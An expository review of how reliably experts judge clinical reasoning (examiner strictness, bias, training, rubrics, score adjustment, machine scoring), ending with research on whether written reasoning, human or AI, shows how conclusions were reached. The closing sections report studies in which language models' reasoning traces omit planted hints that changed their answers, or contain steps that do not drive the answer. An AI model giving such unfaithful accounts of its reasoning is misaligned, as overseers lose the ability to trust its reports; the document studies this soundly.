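Examiners call strict colleagues hawks and lenient ones doves. To measure how much they differ, researchers need several examiners to judge the same candidates, since an examiner who gives low marks may have seen weak candidates. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, used a British examination for physicians that meets this requirement. Two examiners watch each candidate perform seven tasks and mark each task independently. The data covered 10,145 candidates, 1,259 examiners and 142,030 marks.

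Most pairs of examiners never worked together, but the researchers could compare them through shared colleagues. If A is stricter than B, and B is stricter than C, then A is probably stricter than C. The researchers put all the examiners on one scale with a statistical model:

log(P / (1 − P)) = C − T − M − E

Here P is the probability that a candidate receives a particular mark instead of the one below it. C is the candidate's ability, T the difficulty of the task, M the difficulty of reaching that mark, and E the examiner's strictness.

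Differences between candidates accounted for 87% of the combined variance from candidates, examiners and tasks. Differences in examiners' strictness accounted for 12%, and differences between tasks for 1%. The standard deviation of strictness was 0.33 on the model's scale. Under the model, a candidate with a 50% chance of passing with an average examiner would have a 42% chance with an examiner one standard deviation stricter, and a 58% chance with one who was one standard deviation more lenient.

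Examiners' strictness was fairly stable. The researchers estimated it separately for earlier and later examinations, which involved different candidates and different pairings. Among the 157 examiners who had judged at least 200 candidates, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.60. More experienced examiners were slightly stricter, with a correlation of 0.08.

Examiners' strictness made little difference to the final results, because ten examiners assessed each candidate. Adjusting the marks for strictness would have left 95.9% of pass-or-fail decisions unchanged, while changing a fail to a pass for 2.6% of candidates and a pass to a fail for 1.5%. Strictness can affect results more when there are fewer examiners. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* cites a 2008 OSCE on communication skills in which strictness accounted for 44% of the variation in scores, and differences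 between students accounted for only 10%.

The British model also leaves out disagreement about which candidates are better, so the 87% does not measure the examination's reliability. In the Dutch study by Haring and colleagues, this kind of disagreement accounted for far more of the variation than general harshness did. So although leniency is the best-measured cause of disagreement, it may not be the largest.

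### Irrelevant influences on scores

Researchers have carefully studied whether a candidate's sex and ethnicity influence examiners' judgments, partly because women and white candidates have higher pass rates in the British physicians' examination. These gaps do not prove bias, since groups of candidates may differ in preparation, opportunities or first language.

McManus, Elder and Dacre (2013), in *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners*, compared each examiner's marks with those of every colleague who had watched the same candidates. After correcting for the large number of comparisons, they found no examiner with a significant sex bias. They found a significant ethnicity bias in three of 1,649 examiners in an older version of the examination and one of 1,333 in a newer version.

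Without that correction, 9.6% of examiners in the older version differed significantly from their colleagues in how they treated white and non-white candidates. As a control, the researchers also compared candidates with odd and even examination numbers, which should not affect judgement, and the figure was 6.1%. Some examiners may therefore have had small biases that the stricter test missed. Similar numbers of examiners favoured each group relative to their colleagues. This method could not detect a prejudice that all the examiners shared, because it compared them only with one another.

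An experiment with matched videos can detect a shared bias. Yeates and colleagues filmed each of their scripts twice, once with a white British actor and once with a British Asian actor. Scores for knowledge and communication both averaged 3.9 whichever actor the examiners saw, and the content and tone of their written feedback did not differ either. Yet the examiners seemed to have stereotypes in mind, since they recognised words associated with Asian stereotypes faster than neutral words. The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of 0.35 points on the seven-point scale, so it is strong evidence against a large bias in this setting. But each examiner watched only three videos, and tiredness might strengthen the influence of stereotypes during a long examination.

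In *Does candidate race influence simulated patient ratings in standardised assessments*, Brown, Sebastian and colleagues (2025) got less consistent results from 163 people who play patients in examinations and also score the candidates. These simulated patients scored communication and professional skills out of 8. In the performance scripted to fail, the black candidate scored a median of one point lower than the white candidate. In the borderline performance, the black candidate scored two points higher than the white candidate, and the Chinese candidate scored one point higher. Scores for clear passes did not differ significantly between candidates.

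Brown and colleagues suggest that raters who were unsure about a borderline candidate might have tried to compensate for possible bias. A simpler possible explanation is that the raters were responding to an individual actor's manner, since only one actor represented each non-white group. The researchers looked for differences in manner in the relevant videos and found none that seemed to explain the scores.

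Sex and ethnicity can also appear to affect marks because the groups differ in other ways. Pulse's *MRCGP examiners ‘do not favour their own’, claims study* describes an analysis of the examination for British general practitioners. Marks initially seemed to depend on how candidates' and examiners' characteristics matched, but almost all these differences disappeared in a fuller analysis, though an effect of gender remained.

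The evidence on appearance and accent is mixed. Brown and colleagues cite studies in which tattoos and unusual hair colours lowered ratings, raised them or made no difference. They also cite conflicting results for a Liverpool accent, although one of those experiments was about trust in artificial voices rather than clinical examinations.

Examiners may give higher scores to candidates from their own school. In *Interrater reliability in the assessment of physiotherapy students* (Gittinger, Lemos and colleagues, 2022), teachers from two German schools scored videos of students from both. Teachers tended to give their own school's students better overall ratings. The teachers may have favoured these students, or the students may have learned exactly what their own teachers wanted. The study tested hands-on treatment skills, not reasoning, and students from the two schools performed different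 exercises.

Confidence and fluency are harder to classify. In *Workplace-based assessment*, up to a quarter of raters considered whether the doctor demonstrated confidence. Confidence is relevant to whether a patient will trust a doctor but not to whether a diagnosis follows from the evidence, and the percentages do not show whether confident doctors scored higher. For written reasoning, the main risk is that raters will mistake fluent, grammatical prose for sound argument. The ethnicity experiments do not measure this risk, because they changed the speaker and kept the words as similar as possible. A test would need to present the same argument in both polished and clumsy prose.

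### Is disagreement error or information?

Gingerich and colleagues distinguish three interpretations of disagreement between examiners. The first two assume that each performance has one true standard, so any variation between examiners is error. The third allows several legitimate views of the same performance. The table gives the explanation behind each interpretation, the evidence that would favour it, and what it implies for averaging examiners' scores.

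| Reading | Why examiners disagree | Evidence that would favour it | Consequence for averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners are trainable | They do not know the criteria or apply them wrongly | Training brings scores closer together and closer to a well-founded standard | Averaging reduces the error that remains, but better training should reduce the number of examiners needed |
| Examiners are fallible | Memory and attention are limited, and context influences judgement | Irrelevant changes, such as the order of candidates, still alter scores after training | Averaging cancels independent errors but not shared ones |
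| Examiners are meaningfully idiosyncratic | Experience leads experts to notice and value different things | An examiner's distinctive view recurs and predicts something that the others miss | Averaging can hide useful differences |

Kogan and colleagues found in interviews that examiners used different standards, which fits the first reading. An examination board could tell examiners whether to compare a resident with other beginners or with an independent doctor, and how to combine scores for separate skills. But instruction does not always help. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* describes a trial in which a 90-minute workshop made physicians stricter but not measurably more accurate. A single trial of a short workshop does not show that all training is ineffective. *Teaching raters to see* treats judging as a skill that raters have to develop, and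 argues that giving them a rubric is not enough.

The contrast experiment is the best support for the second reading. Experienced examiners failed candidates because the previous three were good, which nobody would defend. Gingerich and colleagues note that such influences are often unconscious, and that a more detailed checklist could make them worse by giving examiners more to think about. On this view, a board needs several examiners whose errors are independent. If all the examiners see the candidates in the same order, contrast effects will push their scores in the same direction, and averaging will not remove the error.

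The third reading best fits disagreement about which candidates are better. Gingerich and colleagues compare expert examiners with expert diagnosticians, who quickly recognise what matters in a complicated situation. Two experts with different experience may each recognise something real. A board could then collect judgements until further ones added no new interpretations, a point researchers call saturation, instead of aiming for high reliability. This would preserve a minority view that several examiners had reached independently.

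Suppose five examiners give a student's reasoning 8 out of 10 because it is concise and goes straight to the most likely disease. Another five give it 2 because it never considers a dangerous alternative. The average is 5, though none of them thinks the reasoning is mediocre. Averaging labels for the steps in a language model's reasoning could cause the same problem. If half the labellers call a step correct and half call it wrong, the average is 0.5 whether they were unsure or understood the step in two different ways.

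There is still little evidence for the third reading. Gingerich and colleagues cite research in which experienced assessors picked up signs that correlated with trainees' later performance. This supports relying on experienced assessors, but it does not show that their disagreements are informative. An examiner's consistency is not enough to show this either, since a hawk can be consistently strict without knowing anything special about a candidate. The Dutch raters' disagreement about which students were better could reflect halo effects, real differences in what they valued, or both. Asking the same raters to score the same students again months later would separate lasting views from passing ones. Comparing the lasting views with the students' later work would then help show which were informative.

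Some disagreements have a definite answer. The resident who discussed condoms cannot have been both very comfortable and embarrassed at the same moment, so at least one teacher misread him. But two patients could react differently to the same manner, so two examiners who predict different reactions could both be right.

Gingerich and colleagues suggest that how to interpret examiners' disagreement depends on the task. They compare clinical tasks to football goals of different sizes. Inserting a catheter into a large vein has a small goal because evidence and checklists specify how to do it safely. Breaking bad news has a larger goal because the best approach depends on the patient, though some approaches are still wrong. Reasoning includes both kinds of task. Whether a doctor misread a potassium result has a definite answer, so if examiners disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Whether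 to scan a patient with abdominal pain today or wait until tomorrow depends on how the examiner weighs the risks, and competent examiners may disagree even when they understand the case equally well.

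## What makes expert judgements of reasoning more reliable?

Examining boards can make scores more reliable by using more raters and more cases, but both are expensive. They can also try cheaper ways to improve the judgements themselves, such as training, detailed rubrics, discussion between raters, statistical correction and automated scoring. The evidence for most of these methods is weaker than their popularity suggests, and some increase agreement between raters without making scores more accurate.

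### Training the raters

*Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* distinguishes four kinds of training. Rater error training warns examiners about common mistakes of judgement. Performance dimension training explains what each item on the form covers, and behavioural observation training teaches examiners to notice and remember what a candidate did. In frame-of-reference training, examiners score sample performances, compare their scores with one another's or with an expert panel's, and discuss the differences to develop a common standard. Frame-of-reference training ought to help, since examiners compare residents with many different standards.

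A randomised trial at an American academic medical centre combined all four kinds in one workshop. Researchers assigned 31 doctors who supervise residents in clinics to attend the workshop immediately or later. Both groups rated videotaped encounters on the mini-CEX at the start and four weeks later, before the second group had any training. The ICC rose from 0.40 to 0.43 among the trained doctors and from 0.43 to 0.53 among the untrained ones. The difference between the groups was not significant, and training did not improve accuracy either. With so few doctors, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but the ICC rose less in the trained group. Among all the doctors who eventually attended a workshop, confidence in using the form rose from 3.8 to 4.4 out of 6.

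The same researchers found an apparent improvement in daily practice. The ICC of the doctors' ratings of live encounters rose from 0.18 in the year before the workshop to 0.34 in the year after it. But the typical error in a score, the standard error of measurement, hardly changed. If the error stayed the same, the ICC could rise that much only if the variance between residents' scores more than doubled. The doctors may have met a more varied group of residents or become more willing to use the whole scale.

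Longer training has worked somewhat better. In *Can Rater Training Improve the Quality and Accuracy of Workplace-Based Assessment*, Kogan, Dine and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 94 physicians to a training programme or a control group, and 77 completed the study. The programme took six hours over three months, starting in person and continuing online. Before and after it, the physicians watched ten scripted videos, wrote comments, and rated how much supervision each resident would need. Afterwards, 58.1% of the trained group's supervision ratings were accurate, compared with 49.7% of the control group's.

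Trained physicians also made more observations in their comments than the control group, both accurate (an average of 6.14 against 4.33) and inaccurate (3.53 against 2.41). Calculated from these averages, about 64% of the observations were accurate in both groups. Kogan and colleagues add that inappropriate strictness offset some of the benefit of training.

Six hours per examiner is a lot for a medical school that needs dozens of examiners. Yeates, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the influence of video-based benchmarking (VBB) on examiner variability*, tested a 35-minute alternative on 171 examiners from 12 British medical schools. The performances examiners have recently seen are known to shift their standards, and the researchers hoped to use this effect to make those standards more alike. Just before scoring, examiners in the intervention group watched an excellent and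 a borderline student at the same station, learned what score an expert panel had given each and why, and discussed the differences. They then scored two new students. The control group scored the same two students without this preparation.

The benchmark videos did not reduce the spread of scores. On a scale from 6 to 27, the median distance from the group's average was 3.02 marks with the videos and 2.51 without them, and the difference was not significant. The videos did affect the pass-or-fail verdict on the weaker student, whom the panel had narrowly failed. Of the examiners who had seen the videos, 37% failed this student, compared with 21% of the control group.

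Yeates and colleagues treat the second result as a gain in accuracy, but the examiners may simply have become stricter. The share who failed the good student also rose, from 6% to 11%, although that difference could be due to chance. The panel is also not a very firm standard for the weaker student, because its 11 members' scores for that performance ranged from 10 to 21 even after discussion.

The researchers also reported that benchmarking brought outlying examiners closer to the rest when they scored the weaker student, but this comparison probably overstates the videos' effect. The researchers identified outliers by the score each examiner gave the first video they watched. This was a benchmark video for the intervention group, but one of the two videos used to measure the result for the control group. An extreme score is partly due to chance, so examiners who give one usually score the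 next video less extremely. This could bring the intervention group's outliers closer to the rest on both measured videos, but the control group's outliers on only one.

Still, other evidence suggests that training helps weak raters most. Kogan and colleagues found that physicians with less rating skill at the start may benefit most. *Examiner training and calibration* describes a similar result in a trial with physiotherapists, where two 90-minute online discussions improved accuracy for at least a month, but not among raters who were already accurate. Examiners also have to accept the standard. For *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment*, Edwards, Yeates and colleagues (2025) interviewed examiners about benchmark videos. Some had dismissed the panel's score because they found its justification unconvincing.

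### Specific rubrics

A rubric settles some disagreements before scoring starts. Cianciolo, LaVoie and Parker show how much detail this can require in *Machine scoring of medical students’ written clinical reasoning*, which examines essays in which students justify a diagnosis. With an older rubric, raters judged three aspects of the essay as poor, borderline, competent or excellent, and had to decide for themselves what most of those words meant. The refined version has four criteria: the range of diagnoses considered, the use of findings, the choice of tests, and the thought process. It describes each level in a sentence or more, and a version for a chest-pain case adds a sample essay for each level.

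Detailed criteria can lead a rater to grade the reasoning process even when grading the conclusion would give a different result. In the chest-pain case, the stronger sample essays on the range of diagnoses conclude that the patient has unstable angina, a dangerous shortage of blood to the heart. The sample rated "poor" reaches the same conclusion but considers few alternatives. The sample rated "borderline" ranks stable angina, a less urgent condition, first but discusses far more alternatives. A rater who went by the diagnosis alone would have ranked the "poor" sample above the "borderline" one.

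Raters may not need to be doctors if the rubric is detailed enough. Daniel and colleagues report that on an essay test, scores from non-physicians using a specific rubric had a correlation of 0.87 with physicians' scores. That is high, but a correlation ignores differences in strictness. The correlation would have been the same if the non-physicians had given every essay two marks fewer.

One interpretation is that experts are still necessary, but only to write the rubric. They decide which findings matter, and any careful reader can then look for them. A less favourable interpretation is that the rubric has reduced the task to one that needs no expertise. A non-physician can see that a student cited a normal chest X-ray as evidence against pneumonia, but judging whether an argument the rubric doesn't cover is sound takes medical knowledge. Physicians who also confine themselves to the rubric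 will agree with the non-physicians and miss the same things.

The high correlation is consistent with both interpretations. A better test would include essays with unusual but sound arguments, and essays that mention all the right findings but connect them badly. If non-physicians using the rubric still matched physicians who had no rubric, the rubric would have captured the physicians' judgement. Different professions agree much less when they judge the overall quality of care. In the American record reviews that *Health Care Quality* describes, agreement between nurses and physicians on quality was only slightly better than chance.

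The main drawback of a specific rubric is that somebody has to write one for each case. Raters seem to find this worthwhile. In a study of students' patient notes at several medical schools, they preferred case-specific guidelines with clear points. A medical school can reuse a rubric for a hundred students who see the same simulated patient, but labellers who judge a language model's answers to thousands of different questions would need a new one for almost every question.

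### Discussion between reviewers

A study of American hospital records found that when two reviewers discuss their disagreements, they agree much more with each other, but their agreement with other reviewers barely changes. Discussion might be expected to help more than this, because one reviewer may have missed a test result or misread the question.

Thirteen physicians completed 741 reviews of 95 records, all for patients who had suffered a serious event such as kidney failure or a dangerous potassium level. They first judged independently how far medical care had caused the event and how good the care had been. Then they discussed each record in pairs, cleared up factual discrepancies and rated it again. The researchers calculated reliability both between the members of a pair and between physicians from different pairs.

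| Judgement | Comparison | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did care cause the event? | Same pair | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Did care cause the event? | Different pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Overall quality of care | Same pair | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Overall quality of care | Different pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Discussion raised agreement within pairs but not between them, so each pair seems to have developed its own view. If discussion had mainly corrected oversights, all the pairs should have moved towards the same answer. Partners agreed more than strangers even before they discussed a record, which suggests that working together had already given them shared habits.

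Discussion would therefore have made a pair's average rating for quality of care barely more reliable. Assuming that the spread of ratings stayed the same, the average's reliability for predicting other pairs' ratings was about 0.21 before discussion and 0.22 after it. The average rating of two physicians from different pairs, who had never discussed the record together, would have had a reliability of 0.25. Discussion also takes extra time, so on these figures a hospital would do better to average two separate opinions.

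This affects how to read other high agreement figures, such as the one for the R-IDEA rubric, whose raters had also talked through their disagreements. A company that trains labellers in one group and has them resolve disagreements together could get a similarly inflated figure. To find out, it would have to compare labellers from groups that had never met.

### Adjusting for strict and lenient examiners

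A board can also correct examiners' scores after the exam. This requires some performances that several examiners have scored, which many OSCEs lack because each group of examiners sees only its own students.

*Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)* (Yeates, Maluf and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure that creates the missing overlap. Researchers film a few volunteers at every station. All the examiners mark their own students as usual, then score the same videos from their station. A statistical model, similar to the one for hawks and doves in the British physicians' examination, uses the video scores to estimate how strict each group of examiners is and adjusts every student's total.

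Suppose group A gives the videos an average of 18 marks and group B gives them 20. Group A is 1 mark stricter than the midpoint of 19, and group B is 1 mark more lenient. Adjusting for this difference would raise a student with 17 marks from group A to 18 and lower a student with 18 marks from group B to 17, which reverses their order.

*Inter-school variations in the standard of examiners’ graduation-level OSCE judgements* (Yeates, Maluf and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a six-station examination at four British medical schools. Scores ran from 6 to 27.

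| School | Examiners' average score for the same videos | Students failing before adjustment | Students failing after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.55 | 1 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| 2 | 16.52 | 9 of 23 | 2 of 23 |
| 3 | 17.67 | 3 of 17 | 2 of 17 |
| 4 | 19.96 | 0 of 23 | 5 of 23 |

The number of failures would have risen only from 13 to 14, but 17 of the 87 students would have received a different result. At the school with the strictest examiners, most of the students who failed would have passed.

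Differences this large may be unusual. They came from a voluntary practice test with only 12 or 13 examiners at each school. In the 2023 study, which used a real examination at two sites of a single school, the strictest and most lenient groups differed by 1.85 marks, and adjusting the scores changed the pass-or-fail result for only one of 126 students. The 2026 trial of benchmark videos found no significant difference between 12 schools, although it covered only one station and some schools supplied few examiners.

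The size of the difference matters because adjustment can make scores less accurate. *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences* (Yeates and McCray, 2024) simulated examinations with known true scores for each student. The results below are for 12 stations, with four videos per station and 80% of examiners scoring them.

| Difference in strictness between schools, as a share of the scale | Students whose scores became more accurate | Change in average error |
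|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49% | +2% |
| 5% | 59% | −17% |
| 10% | 75% | −44% |
| 20% | 92% | −71% |

The model estimates each group's strictness from a few video scores, which contain random error. The correction removes more error than it adds when the groups really differ, but otherwise it mostly adjusts scores in response to that random error. Yeates and McCray therefore recommend that schools keep the original scores and use the videos only to monitor examiners, unless the difference between groups is around 10% to 20% of the scale. Even for monitoring, schools have needed two to three weeks to collect the video scores and about another week to analyse them. In the 2023 study, examiners completed fewer than half of the scorings they were asked for.

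Adjustment also corrects only for general strictness, which contributed little to the disagreement in the Dutch study of filmed students. *Profiling quality of care* divides the variance in reviewers' ratings of patient records into differences between patients, differences in reviewers' strictness, and noise. For patients with high blood pressure, these were 0.75, 0.15 and 0.72, so a single review had a reliability of 0.75 / 1.62, or 0.46. Removing the differences in strictness would raise it only to 0.75 / 1.47, or 0.51. For acute conditions, the same calculation raises reliability from 0.16 to 0.20.

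### Scoring by machine

Experts take a long time to score written reasoning, which limits how often medical schools can test it. One solution is to have experts score a sample and fit a statistical model that predicts their ratings. The simplest model is a regression equation that weights the features of a candidate's work to match the experts' scores as closely as possible. The measurement researcher Brian Clauser and colleagues developed this approach for computer-simulated cases. Cianciolo and colleagues trained an algorithm on experts' ratings of diagnostic essays, using their refined rubric.

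A model of this kind can be more accurate than any of the experts who trained it. Suppose that the variance in experts' ratings of a set of essays has three independent sources:

- 40 units come from the real quality of the reasoning.
- 20 units come from a bias that all the experts share, such as a preference for long essays.
- 40 units come from random error, which differs from one expert to the next.

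A model trained on enough ratings will average out random error, because nothing in an essay predicts whether its rater was tired or had just read a brilliant one. But an essay's length does predict the experts' ratings, so the model will learn to give higher scores for length just as reliably as for good reasoning. At best, its scores would contain the 40 units of quality and the 20 units of bias.

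| | One expert | Ideal model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of score variance due to real quality | 40 / 100 = 40% | 40 / 60 = 67% |
| Share due to the shared bias | 20 / 100 = 20% | 20 / 60 = 33% |
| Correlation with real quality | √0.40 = 0.63 | √0.67 = 0.82 |

The model is the better judge, but the bias makes up a larger share of its scores. More ratings from the same kind of expert would not reduce the bias. It also becomes easier to exploit, because a student who discovers that length raises the model's scores can rely on this every time.

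Checking the model against experts would not reveal the problem. In this example, two experts' ratings would correlate at 0.60, while the model's scores would correlate with either expert's at √0.60, or about 0.77. A developer could accurately report that the model agrees with experts better than experts agree with one another, even if the 20 units were the real quality and the 40 units were the bias.

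The choice of experts determines which errors the ratings share. If one examiner supplies all the ratings, the model will learn that examiner's strictness and personal preferences, because they are as predictable as anything else in the data. If two physicians settle their differences by discussion, the model will learn the view they developed together. Ratings from many experts working separately give a model the best chance of learning what experts in general think.

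The sample essays that guide expert raters can also pass on errors. In Cianciolo and colleagues' chest-pain case, one essay rated "excellent" for its use of findings reports a normal ECG. Three other sample essays on the same case report abnormalities that suggest the heart isn't getting enough blood. The students may have seen different versions of the case. If they all saw the same version, raters learn from the sample to reward a serious misreading, and a model trained on their ratings could learn to do the same.

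A large language model can apply a written rubric without first learning from ratings of that case, which removes much of the cost. But a medical school would still depend on experts, because it would usually decide whether to trust the model's scores by comparing them with experts' scores. If it keeps whichever model or instructions match best, it will favour those that share the experts' biases. To detect a shared bias, the school would need evidence from outside the ratings. For example, it could lengthen an essay without adding to its argument and see whether the score rises.

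## Does written reasoning show how the conclusion was reached?

Better raters and rubrics can improve the judgement of a text, but they cannot establish that the text describes the reasoning behind the conclusion. A doctor's note or a model's chain of thought can be persuasive without being an accurate account of that reasoning. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how far to trust people's accounts of their own thinking, and researchers now test models' accounts by experiment.

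### What people can report about their own thinking

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 passersby chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it had mattered, virtually everyone said no.

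In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent, where the expected answer was "Tide". Across eight such tasks, learning the related pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Asked why they had said "Tide", students almost never mentioned the pairs. They said that it was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. These reasons may well have been true, but they cannot explain why students gave the expected answer twice as often after learning the related pair.

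Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Maier. Participants had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Participants typically solved the problem within 45 seconds of this hint, by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third said that the hint had helped, even after persistent questioning. Participants who had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirled on a cord, all credited that hint and denied that the real one had played any part.

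Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour as an outsider would, by picking a cause that seems plausible. In several of the experiments, people who had only read a description of the situation predicted much the same influences as the participants reported. On this theory, people often explain themselves correctly because the plausible cause is often the real one, so a correct explanation is not evidence that they observed their own thinking.

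These studies have limits. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The interviewers also asked their questions after the decision, and Nisbett and Wilson accept that interrupting people mid-thought might produce better reports.

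Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that how well people can report their thinking depends largely on when they report it. In their model, people who think aloud during a task can report whatever they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory, which holds only a few items at once. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 might say "315" along the way, because they have to keep the result of 7 × 45 in mind. Someone adding 3 and 4 has no steps to report, because the answer comes straight from long-term memory. People who explain their thinking later have lost some of what was in short-term memory and may fill the gaps by inference.

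Reports made during a task can match behaviour very closely. Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting experiment in which participants stated their rule on every trial. The participants put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Sorting cards by a rule is much simpler than diagnosing a patient, so the result shows how accurate such reports can be in good conditions.

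Ericsson and Simon also thought that many of Nisbett and Wilson's questions could not be answered from memory. A participant who has experienced only one version of an experiment cannot remember how the other version would have affected them. In Maier's experiment, everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step reported the hint. The people who left it out said the solution came to them all at once.

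The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and can often report intermediate results. Ericsson and Simon accept that people sometimes invent explanations, and that even a good report can be incomplete. They quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a record of thinking aloud is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". On either view, the shoppers would not report an influence they never noticed, such as the position of the stockings.

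### The doctor who recognises a disease at once

Suppose a doctor sees a band of blisters on one side of a patient's chest and immediately thinks of shingles. The doctor later writes that the rash is painful, follows a single nerve and stops at the midline. All of this is true and supports the diagnosis. But according to Ericsson and Simon, direct recognition may take only 50 to 100 milliseconds and leaves no intermediate steps in short-term memory. The note is therefore a justification written afterwards.

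*10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* describes an "expertise paradox", in which doctors find it harder to explain their reasoning to novices as they get better at recognising patterns. The senior clinicians interviewed for *Using theory to interpret how senior clinicians define, learn, and teach* described much of their reasoning as automatic and unconscious. One tried to make it visible "when I justify a diagnosis". The most skilled doctors may therefore give raters the least complete accounts of their reasoning, and they can also lose marks on checklists for skipping steps.

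Asking the doctor to think aloud during the case helps only partly. *A think-aloud study to inform the design of radiograph interpretation practice* cites research in which people who thought aloud were as accurate as people who worked in silence. But voicing a thought is different from explaining it. Ericsson and Simon describe a study in which clinical psychologists took two or three times as long to make judgements when they had to explain them. They suggest that explaining turned quick recognition into a more deliberate process. An examiner who keeps asking "why?" may therefore be grading reasoning that the doctor did only because of the questions.

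*Dual processing theory and expertsʼ reasoning* had experts answer examination questions first and think aloud immediately afterwards, so that speaking would not disturb fast recognition. However, the experts could then reconstruct what they did. Daniel and colleagues warn that even doctors who speak during the task may voice only their conscious reasoning.

A doctor's note can be enough for a rater to judge whether the evidence supports a diagnosis of shingles, even if it doesn't show how the doctor reached that diagnosis. But the note could mislead a rater who wants to predict whether the doctor will be right about the next rash. A doctor who thought of shingles only because the last three patients had it could write the same note.

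### Testing a model's account

Researchers call a language model's stated reasoning faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. They cannot measure this by reading the text alone, so they usually change something and see whether the answer or the text changes with it.

| Test | What researchers do | Result that counts against the text |
|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | Add a suggested answer to the question | The answer switches to the suggestion, but the text does not mention it |
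| Filler | Replace the whole chain of thought with dots | The answer stays the same |
| Altered step | Put a mistake in one step and have the model continue from there | The answer stays the same |
| Unlearning | Adjust the model's parameters to remove one reasoning step | The answer stays the same |
| Contradictory questions | Ask whether A is larger than B, then whether B is larger than A | The model answers "yes" to both and argues for each |

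The best-known results come from planting hints in prompts. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert or a pattern in the positions of the correct answers. These features changed the models' answers but were not mentioned in their explanations.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test in 2025 to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long trace before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a rater should not take length as a sign of completeness.

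More recent models vary widely in how often they acknowledge using a hint, so the low rates from 2025 are not a fixed property of reasoning models. Young gave 12 models with publicly available weights 498 multiple-choice questions containing six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the share in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did.

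Deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint is itself a rating task, and raters can disagree. Young reports that three automatic methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall acknowledgment rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance. Small differences between models in these studies therefore mean little.

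Researchers also disagree about what it proves when a trace leaves out a hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any explanation in words has to compress a complicated computation, so it can be incomplete without being false. They planted hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" in questions for three small models. The hint test classed at least 80% of the resulting traces as unfaithful, but many of those same traces passed the filler and unlearning tests, including more than half in some models. Which model did best also depended on the test.

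To separate incomplete traces from unfaithful ones, Zaman and Srivastava generated many traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one in a group would mention the hint. With groups of 16, this chance was nearly 90% for one model when the hint came from the professor, but below 50% for the other two models. Larger groups made little difference when the hint was in metadata or a visual mark.

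The 90% figure could hold even if most traces omit the hint. If each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 would is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A rater, who normally reads one trace, would then usually find no mention of the hint. Zaman and Srivastava are right that omission does not prove the rest of the text false. But if a model chose an answer because a professor had suggested it, a rater who grades the medical argument in the trace has missed an important part of how the model reached that answer.

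The mismatch can also appear without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies, such as a model giving different arguments for the same answer to contradictory questions. Reasoning models did better than other models, but their traces were still not entirely faithful.

### When the written steps carry the answer

A trace can mention every influence on the answer without affecting that answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether the answer depends on the written steps. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps and changed one step, for example by replacing a 2 with a 7 or inserting a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. Then they deleted everything after the change and had the model continue. The model could ignore the mistake and answer correctly,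 point out the mistake and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer.

The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, over 21,238 continuations.

| Questions | Normal accuracy | Continuations that followed the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Academic knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On school mathematics, 94.5% of the continuations reached the right answer without commenting on the mistake, so the answer mostly did not depend on the written steps. On harder questions, it depended on them much more often. The kind of mistake explains little of this difference. When Jia and Mu made the same kind of numerical change in difficult multi-step arithmetic problems, the model followed it 64.5% of the time.

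The 40.9% figure is probably too high. In a random sample of the harder tasks, human annotators judged that the model had followed the mistake in 24% of cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The annotators' figures were 15% for academic knowledge and 0% for school mathematics, so the rate still rose with difficulty. A second small model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the same trend. A third, trained on a reasoning model's outputs, followed far fewer mistakes, and its rate did not rise steadily with difficulty. None of the three had more than nine billion parameters, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's leading models.

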